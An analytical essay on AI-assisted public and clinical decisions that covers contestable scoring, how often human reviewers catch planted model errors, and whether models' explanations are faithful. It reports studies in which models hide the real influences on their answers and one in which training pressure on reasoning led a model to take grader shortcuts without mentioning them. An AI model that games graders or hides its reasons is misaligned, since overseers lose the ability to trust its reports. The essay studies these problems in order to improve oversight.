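The argument-based system of Freedman and colleagues suits questions on which the evidence conflicts. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores. If *v* is the claim's starting score, *s* the combined strength of the supporting arguments and *a* that of the opposing ones, the final score is:

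*v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if support is stronger

*v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) if opposition is stronger

Suppose the claim that the woman's walking is limited on most days starts with a score of 0.5. The model gives 0.4 to a supporting argument, that she uses a stick, and 0.8 to an opposing one, that she said she could walk 50 metres. The opposing argument is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The system rejects the claim because it accepts only scores above 0.5. The caseworker hears the words "on a good day" and lowers the opposing argument to 0.2. The supporting argument is now stronger by 0.2, so the score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system accepts the claim.

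A reviewer can also add an argument. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) describes both ways of challenging a result, and *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that supports both. A new argument has no effect if another on the same side already has a score of 1, because the scores on each side combine as 1 − (1 − *v*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *v*<sub>2</sub>)….

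The scores are harder to defend than the facts. The caseworker can play the tribunal the words "on a good day", but no recording can show that the opposing argument deserves 0.2 rather than 0.5, and a score of 0.5 would have left the claim rejected. Freedman and colleagues call scoring a single argument quite subjective and expect people to differ widely. Where the rules allow it, a yes-or-no field such as "walking limited on most days" is better for accountability than a score.

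### Correcting a fact or changing a weight

The caseworker can use a recording as evidence to enter "Yes" for limited walking, which changes one woman's claim. Raising the score for limited walking from 6 to 8 would change the claim of everyone who cannot walk far but needs no other help. That is a change of benefit policy, and it should come from whoever has the legal power to set the rules.

Removing credit history from the loan formula was a change of the second kind, because the applicant's circumstances stayed the same and the lender would now judge everybody by a different standard. *IDEA* gives credit weights in which a good credit history adds 1.43 to the total and a poor one adds nothing. Deleting that weight would not help anyone with a poor history, and it would lower the chances of everyone with a good one unless the lender also raised the starting value.

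*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* applies this distinction in a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system uses a shared set of arguments drawn from clinical guidelines, each of which applies only under certain conditions. One argument against a treatment applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. If a doctor corrects a patient's score from 40 to 60, and the tumour lies elsewhere, the argument no longer applies to that patient, and other patients are unaffected. If the doctor edits the argument itself, the change affects every later patient who meets its conditions.

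Shared edits stop a mistake from recurring. In one case study, a challenge to a single result substantially improved the system's performance. But a bad edit spreads just as easily. Simpson and colleagues keep a set of cases with known answers and rerun them whenever the rules change, which would reveal some of the errors before they affected real applicants. An agency would also need to record which version of the rules it applied to each claim.

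Systems that build new arguments for every case blur the distinction between correcting a fact and changing a rule. If a caseworker lowers an argument's score for one claimant, the next claimant with the same evidence still gets the original score. Treating like cases differently is a fault in public administration even when each edit seems fair. An agency could avoid this by letting caseworkers correct facts and attach evidence, but letting only people with authority over policy change scores. It would have to restrict changes to definitions in the same way, because a caseworker who privately decides that "most days" means five days a week has changed the rule while appearing to enter a fact.

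### Where the guarantee stops

An applicant cannot correct a fact if the system has no field for it, and the system's list of factors may be incomplete. Three credit analysts named nine factors for judging the German loan applicants. The language model named seven, six of which were on the analysts' list. It missed the customer's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of any guarantor. Adding these raised accuracy by 2.3%. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025), a model listed the factors in a logistics problem 100 times. On average, its lists matched 55.5% of the 26 factors that people had identified in an earlier study. Logistics is very different from benefit claims, though, and the human list may not be right.

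A poor list can also discard most of what a text contains. Grari and colleagues tested a simple concept bottleneck, in which a model tagged each text with concepts and a small decision tree made the prediction from those tags. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 58.1% accuracy on average, compared with 95.1% for their own method, which developed its questions from labelled examples.

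Extraction may be wrong even when the list of factors is good. In a check of 150 cases, the largest Qwen-3 model classified 86.3% of factors correctly. At that rate, if a decision used six factors and errors were independent, all six would be right in only about 41% of cases. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used language models to extract facts from criminal-court opinions, found occasional invented text, especially around special characters and unusual legal terms. The study added a step that aligns the output with the original text, which helps against invented words but not omissions.

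Some criteria are also hard to write as fixed rules. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) built a screening tool for tenants seeking free legal help in Missouri. They wrote code for the formal requirements, such as where the applicant lives. They used a language model to apply the legal aid programmes' own priorities from the written guidelines, because those priorities could change from week to week and used terms such as the "severity" of a repair problem. A tenant can predict what will happen if she corrects her address, but not if she explains that her door has a flimsy lock. The expert who reviewed the tool's conversations found that it sometimes failed to recognise how serious such problems were. If the programmes had added a field for "severe: yes or no", the person or model filling it in would have made the same judgement with less room to explain it.

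Finally, a readable formula may differ from the model it came from. On the loan applicants, the formula was right 68.9% of the time and the same Qwen-3 model reasoning step by step was right 56.0% of the time, so the two must have disagreed about at least 12.9% of applicants. Pafla and colleagues warn that such simplified versions contain categories supplied by the people explaining the model, which users can mistake for the model's own. The difference does no harm if the bank bases its decisions on the formula. But if the bank uses the original model to decide and shows applicants the formula as an explanation, correcting a fact will change the explanation and may not change the decision.

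## How often do reviewers catch a model's errors?

A fixed procedure applies whatever facts the reviewer approves, so any wrong fact the reviewer misses goes into the decision. Some researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in a model's output and observing how people respond. In these and other studies, reviewers' success rates range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the task, the reviewer's experience and how visible the error is. Few of these studies have people check a summary against a source record; most give them advice, which they can follow or ignore without editing anything.

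### Editing a draft

The highest catch rate comes from medical notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers corrected almost nine in ten of the affected notes. But speech recognition tends to produce misheard words, which often look out of place, while a language model's errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text.

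Reviewers also have many errors to catch in notes drafted by language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a companion study in which three commercial AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note, processed the same 142 consultations. Of the resulting 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The figure falls to 24.8% when invented dates and identity details are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied those details. Two of the three scribes wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. The doctor who made the call would know that no examination took place, but an official reading a summary of a colleague's interview has no memory of the interview to check it against.

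Researchers disagree about whether people can find omissions by reading a draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that they cannot, even in principle, without redoing the work. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mentions a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This may be because an expert who knows what a document should contain can notice a gap without redoing the work. For example, a caseworker who knows that the benefit rule depends on what a claimant can do on most days may notice that "can walk 50 metres" leaves out how often the claimant can do so. But that knowledge would not help the caseworker notice the omission of a fact they had no reason to expect, such as a change of medication.

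Good prose may discourage editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference and paid them in a way that encouraged careful work. People wrote some of the abstracts and a model wrote the rest, and only some participants were told the source. Those who weren't told made fewer edits to the model's abstracts than to the human ones, and found the model's more readable. Telling participants the source closed the gap, mainly because they then edited the human abstracts less. The experiment had no planted errors, so fewer edits may mean only that there was less to fix. Still, it gives little reason to expect that labeling text "drafted by AI" will make people check it more carefully.

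Records of real editing are similarly hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Many of the studies measured how much clinicians changed the text, but this doesn't show whether they caught errors, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

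### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

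Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, as scored by assessors who did not know which group each physician was in. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because even the second group received three sound ones. If the six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well with sound advice, physicians still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when the recommendation was wrong. This figure does not exactly measure how often they caught errors, because some of them may never have opened the recommendation. The trial also does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had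 received it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did much worse. They rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but accuracy among very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment did not test a language model.

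Results may differ between studies partly because some outputs are harder to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify independently. On that finding, a caseworker who must search a forty-minute recording to check one sentence would be more likely to defer to the system. The paper also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below what participants achieved without help.

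### Following biased advice

Reviewers can also approve decisions that each look reasonable but together amount to discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, who screened job applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four had similar qualifications, two of them white and two from another group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. After a first round without AI, participants saw recommendations the researchers had written to simulate an AI system.

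Without recommendations, participants favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For a high-status job, the estimated probability that a participant favoured the white candidates was 90% when the simulated system recommended only them, and 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the system had a milder bias, based on the measured preferences of three real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

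The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so following the system was not an obvious mistake in any single round. The pattern appears only when many decisions are compared, which a reviewer working through one file at a time does not do. The participants came from an online panel and had no real vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The staff earned more if the applicant they chose had done well in an earlier task. One group decided without a model's help. Another received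 grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, not language models.

The researchers told the staff that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but staff who used it followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. People deciding alone tended to favour women, while those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

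These professionals often disregarded the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They ignored much of the useful information in the generic model's grades but still absorbed its bias. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An organisation that counts overrides as proof of independent judgement could therefore be badly misled.

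### When people do better with a model

A model can also improve people's decisions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a specially instructed version of GPT-4 with 70 American clinicians. The model analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the clinician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 43 clinicians who first answered with conventional resources alone averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The other 27 saw the analysis before giving their own and averaged 85%. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had used the same cases and found no significant benefit when physicians had access to a language model.

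Among clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group, but not significantly so, and the trial therefore provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on the model.

These results are compatible with the planted-error trials. Everett and colleagues used a model that was right most of the time, so clinicians who deferred to it usually benefited. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, and deference did harm. Deference can raise average accuracy and still let through most of the errors that remain, which is what matters to a claimant whose own summary is wrong.

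### How many errors reach a decision

Suppose the benefit agency's model writes 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain a material error. Reviewers catch and correct 60, so 40 wrong summaries reach a decision. In general:

errors remaining = summaries × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table varies each part of the calculation. All the rates are invented for illustration except the 31.3%, which comes from the study of AI scribes.

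| Situation | Summaries | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors reaching a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Fewer errors in the drafts | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| As many faulty drafts as the AI scribes | 1,000 | 31.3% | 60% | 125 |
| Stronger review | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Weaker review | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Twice the work, same time per summary | 2,000 | 10% | 60% | 80 |
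| Twice the work, half the time per summary | 2,000 | 10% | 30% | 140 |

The last row assumes that halving the review time also halves the catch rate. The real relationship is probably less simple, but a heavier workload can let more errors through both by adding summaries and by weakening the check on each one. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. At that speed, 1,000 summaries would take 75 hours, while playing a forty-minute recording for each would take about 667 hours. An agency that allows only 75 hours leaves its caseworkers no time to listen to the interviews.

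The calculation should also include errors that reviewers introduce. If they introduce an error into 1% of the 900 correct summaries, the total in the starting case rises by nine, from 40 to 49.

A second reviewer who also catches 60% would reduce the original 40 to 16, provided that the two reviewers' misses are independent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers some evidence from automated checkers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined result may have included many. Extra checkers seem worth having, but two people who both read only the summary will probably miss the same errors.

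An average is also weak evidence about an individual case. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a judgement about one generated document does not carry over to another. The 40 wrong summaries look like the 960 sound ones, and all 1,000 have a caseworker's approval. A tribunal therefore cannot conclude from a low error rate that a particular claimant's summary was correct.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

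If a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, ten of the 1,000 summaries would contain an error. If reviewers still catch 60% of these, four would reach a decision. But the catch rate may also fall, because inspectors tend to miss rare errors.

If a model's error rate falls from about 10% to 1%, a caseworker who reviews forty summaries a day goes from seeing about four errors a day to about one every two and a half days. Nearly every careful check then finds nothing wrong, and a quick glance usually gives the same result with less effort. The caseworker also sees too few errors to learn what they look like. Dratsch and colleagues relied on the same process when they began their experiment with ten correct suggestions.

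Suppose the catch rate falls to 20%. Eight errors now reach a decision, twice as many as at 60%, but far fewer than the 40 that got past review with the old model. Any model with an error rate below 4% would do less harm without review than the old model did with it. A falling catch rate is therefore a poor argument against using a better model, but it does weaken the claim that human review is what protects the claimant. At 4.5 minutes per summary, caseworkers would spend 75 hours on review to correct two summaries.

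### What prolonged use does to reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing AI weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Users who get many of these requests stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

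Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions, which could create a feedback loop. If a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, the approval counts as a success. Further training then makes such summaries more common and careful review even less likely, without anyone intending it.

The paper has no experiment of its own. Its evidence includes programmers' reports of losing touch with the code they must approve, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither follows reviewers over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a page of search results is much easier than following an agent through a long plan. That argument is weaker for a caseworker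 who checks one summary at a time. The worry about losing skills applies more directly, because a caseworker who never writes a summary from a recording may gradually lose a sense of which details matter, and new staff may never develop one.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them. He adds that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and shift responsibility onto front-line staff. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that justification to public scrutiny.

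The experiments only partly support Green's first claim, because many physicians reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice, and speech-recognition notes improved greatly after review. The experiments more strongly support his demand for evidence, since a rule that merely requires a human reviewer would be met whether reviewers caught 20% of errors or 90%.

### Which measures improve review

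Warnings about individual cases have some of the best evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part helped because they received everything together. The general caution that Gaudeul and colleagues gave their participants had no such effect, which suggests that a warning should identify which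 output to doubt.

Warnings of this kind depend on software that can recognise the error, and most of it is poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared eight ways of asking a model to check a clinical note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling a sound note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flaw was an omission. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

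If 100 of 1,000 summaries had omissions, those rates would produce about 37 correct warnings and 56 false ones. If only ten had omissions, they would produce about 4 correct warnings and 61 false ones. Caseworkers might soon learn to dismiss the warnings. The agency would also need to check the rates on its own summaries, because the thresholds set on the test notes did not transfer to notes from real products.

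A common proposal is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's answer, because people who have already seen it tend to stay close to it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to overall scores. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial was too small to detect a modest overall difference, and it did not test whether committing to an answer first protects people from planted errors.

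In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers also unexpectedly found that the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the model did. The most likely explanation is that the model was copying from the clinician's answer, so its agreement was only weak evidence that the clinician was right. A benefit agency could avoid this by having the caseworker note the main facts from the recording while the model drafts its summary separately. That would take nearly as long as writing the summary by hand, so it may be practical only for a sample of files or the most serious cases.

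The argument for linking each sentence to its source is more indirect. If people defer more when checking is difficult, a link that opens the recording at the right moment should help, but it will do little for a caseworker who sees it and doesn't click. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

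Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in the output to check whether reviewers notice them, and giving a break or retraining to those who don't. They report no measured improvement in catch rates, but planting errors would at least make reviewers encounter them more often. If an agency planted 50 errors among 1,000 summaries that already contained ten real ones, a caseworker would encounter an error in about one file in 17 instead of one in 100. The agency could also use the planted errors to measure its catch rate, as long as it removed every one before anyone decided the claim.

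Training people about their own prejudices has shown at most a small effect. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test before they screened candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants were up to 13% more likely than the others to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

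Slower approval has the least direct support. Mitchell and colleagues suggest delaying the model's output, asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, and requiring them to verify the output explicitly before a consequential step. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which gives providers a commercial reason to leave such features out. A delay also does nothing by itself. A caseworker might hear the claimant say "on a good day" if given ten more minutes with the recording, but not if the "approve" button is just greyed out for ten seconds.

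## Can the model's own explanation serve as the reasons for a decision?

When an agency decides by applying a fixed procedure to the facts, it can take its reasons from that procedure. When a language model recommends the outcome instead, the only explanation may be one the model writes. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but many of these are unfaithful, and readers usually cannot tell which.

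### Plausible and faithful explanations

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also explain an answer after giving it. It generates both kinds of explanation one token at a time, like the rest of its output.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so a step that could be reversed without affecting the answer does not belong. The answer must depend only on the written steps. The text must also include every factor that had an important effect, though it need not describe every internal calculation. Suppose a model recommends refusing a benefit claim "because the claimant can walk 50 metres". If it still recommends refusal after someone changes the distance to 10 metres, the stated reason probably had little effect on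 the result.

An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it relied partly on a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

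### Changing one feature of the case

Anyone who can run a model can change one feature of a case and see whether the outcome changes, even though nobody can look up the model's reasons directly.

Suppose the benefit agency's model reads a claimant's file, recommends an award or a refusal, and explains why. The agency has already confirmed that she is entitled to apply, so her nationality should make no difference. An auditor runs the file through the model 100 times, changes only the nationality, and runs it another 100 times. The numbers are invented.

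| Version of the file | Runs | Refusals | Explanations that mention nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nationality | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Second nationality | 100 | 45 | 0 |

If the second nationality only pushes the model towards refusal, about 15 of the 45 refusals would not have happened with the first nationality, but nobody can tell which ones. All 45 explanations cite her walking, washing and medical evidence, and each would look acceptable in a decision letter.

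The auditor needs many runs because the model's answers vary. Even with 100 runs of each version, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100 if nationality had no effect. That may be acceptable for one feature, but an auditor who tests 20 features will probably find at least one gap that is due to chance. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features, which here gives 0.25%. The 15-point gap would meet that threshold with 300 runs of each version, but not with 100.

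The edit itself can also affect the model's answer in ways unrelated to the detail being tested. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that artificial edits can make a text unnatural. An auditor can allow for this by also making edits that should not matter, such as changing a street name, and checking how much they change the refusals. The auditor should also look for details that no longer fit, such as a birthplace that contradicts the new nationality.

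Researchers often use a simpler version of the test that involves planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, it calculates the share in which the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. If the model switches 40 answers and its reasoning mentions the influence in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. A low score is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high score is less informative, as Barez and colleagues note, because the reasoning may still omit other influences.

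### From planted hints to loan applications

Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early experiment, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct choice in the prompt always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations defended the answer and never mentioned its position. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Turpin's team also found explanations that justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

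Those models are now obsolete, and later ones were trained to reason step by step. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such models disclose using an answer planted in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. The training seems to help, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1's two figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

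In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about people rather than planted hints. They gave seven models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Software suggested features that might matter, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and recorded which decisions flipped. They reported a feature as a hidden influence if its effect was statistically significant and the models' explanations cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

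Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one. It did not cite religion in either decision. Across all the loan applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which the two decisions differed.

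The hidden gender effects all favoured women, and the hidden racial and ethnic effects all favoured minority applicants. In hiring, the effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The researchers caution that their direction may partly reflect other features of the applications, and that some unmentioned factors may be legitimate. Two of the three sets of applications were synthetic, and the models date from 2025. The method seems able to detect hidden biases, because it found 85% of those that the researchers secretly added to one model's instructions.

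Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden influences than the other models because it mentioned demographic details much more often. In loan cases, it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts that as a mention, even though it doesn't show that the detail had no effect. For the same reason, a tribunal should be careful with a model's assurance that it ignored someone's nationality.

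Other recent evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment and other subjects. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. Depending on the model tested, the explanations gave the predictors between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. For example, a rise from 80% to 85% would be 25% of the possible improvement, because 20 points remained to be gained.

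However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. This case was not typical, because in the income cases a misleading explanation was more likely when the researchers changed a person's education, but not when they changed sex or race.

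Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models, and took this as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The studies differ in models and methods, so the question remains open, and an agency cannot assume that a model can accurately explain why it recommended a refusal.

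Faithfulness probably also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. A model that can recommend a refusal straight from a one-page summary may hardly need the reasoning it writes.

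### When training penalises the reasoning

A provider can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task properly. The penalty also reached the model's written reasoning.

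Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely cause.

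If the benefit agency's provider trained its model never to mention nationality, the explanations would soon look faultless, but nationality could still affect the recommendation. Google cites its own result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An agency should still save this text, because an admission in it may expose a problem that nobody would otherwise have looked for. If the text doesn't mention a factor, that is much weaker evidence that the factor played no part, particularly if training penalised mentioning it. A tribunal that wants to rely on the text therefore needs to know how the provider trained the model.

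### Causes or arguments

One view is that an unfaithful explanation misleads people, so nobody should give it as the reasons for a decision. Barez and colleagues take a moderate version of this view. They would keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but would not accept them as explanations without further checks. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning depended on the text being a true account of how the model worked, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers.

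The other view is that an explanation should be treated as an argument. In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that decision-makers evaluate the considerations in a model's explanation instead of treating them as a report of how the model reached its answer. An appeal court reads a written judgment in a similar way. It checks whether the evidence and the law support the reasons, and does not try to reconstruct the judge's thinking. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

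Some lawyers defend imperfect explanations by comparing models with people. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, concedes that a model's account of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate. But it argues that a loan officer probably doesn't know exactly what led her to refuse a mortgage either, and that the applicant needs only the main factors. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly discusses an experiment with 31 judges in which sympathy for the defendant seemed to influence decisions, although the judges avoided mentioning it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) replies that cognitive scientists do not take people's accounts of their own reasons as direct evidence of causes. By that reasoning, human fallibility is a reason to check both kinds of explanation.

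The claimant's nationality is a hard case for both views. Suppose her evidence is mixed, and the model recommends refusal on the ground that nothing in the file establishes that her walking is limited on most days. That is accurate and relevant, and a tribunal that judges it as an argument may well accept it. In another run, the model recommends an award on the ground that she uses a stick and her doctor describes frequent pain, which is also a reasonable argument. Her nationality affected which argument the model wrote, but even a careful reader could not tell this from the text.

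The view that reasons must be faithful explains what went wrong, but withholding the explanation would not fix the problem. The claimant would still be refused, now without reasons, and the tribunal would have less to examine. The agency also would not know the explanation was unfaithful unless it had run the test.

The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks. An appeal court can set aside a well-argued judgment if the judge had a financial interest in the case, because good reasons do not cure a lack of impartiality. With a model, somebody has to test for impartiality separately from the explanation it gives.

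A model's explanation can therefore help a caseworker who makes the decision and is prepared to defend the reasons as their own. It should not count as evidence of why the model made its recommendation. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the model present the evidence for and against each option and a person draw the conclusion. This removes the recommendation that nationality had influenced, but nationality might still affect how well the model argues each side. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* fixed the decision in advance and still found differences between demographic groups in how well models justified it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, so a caseworker may not notice that the model argued one side better.

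### A true reason that does not help

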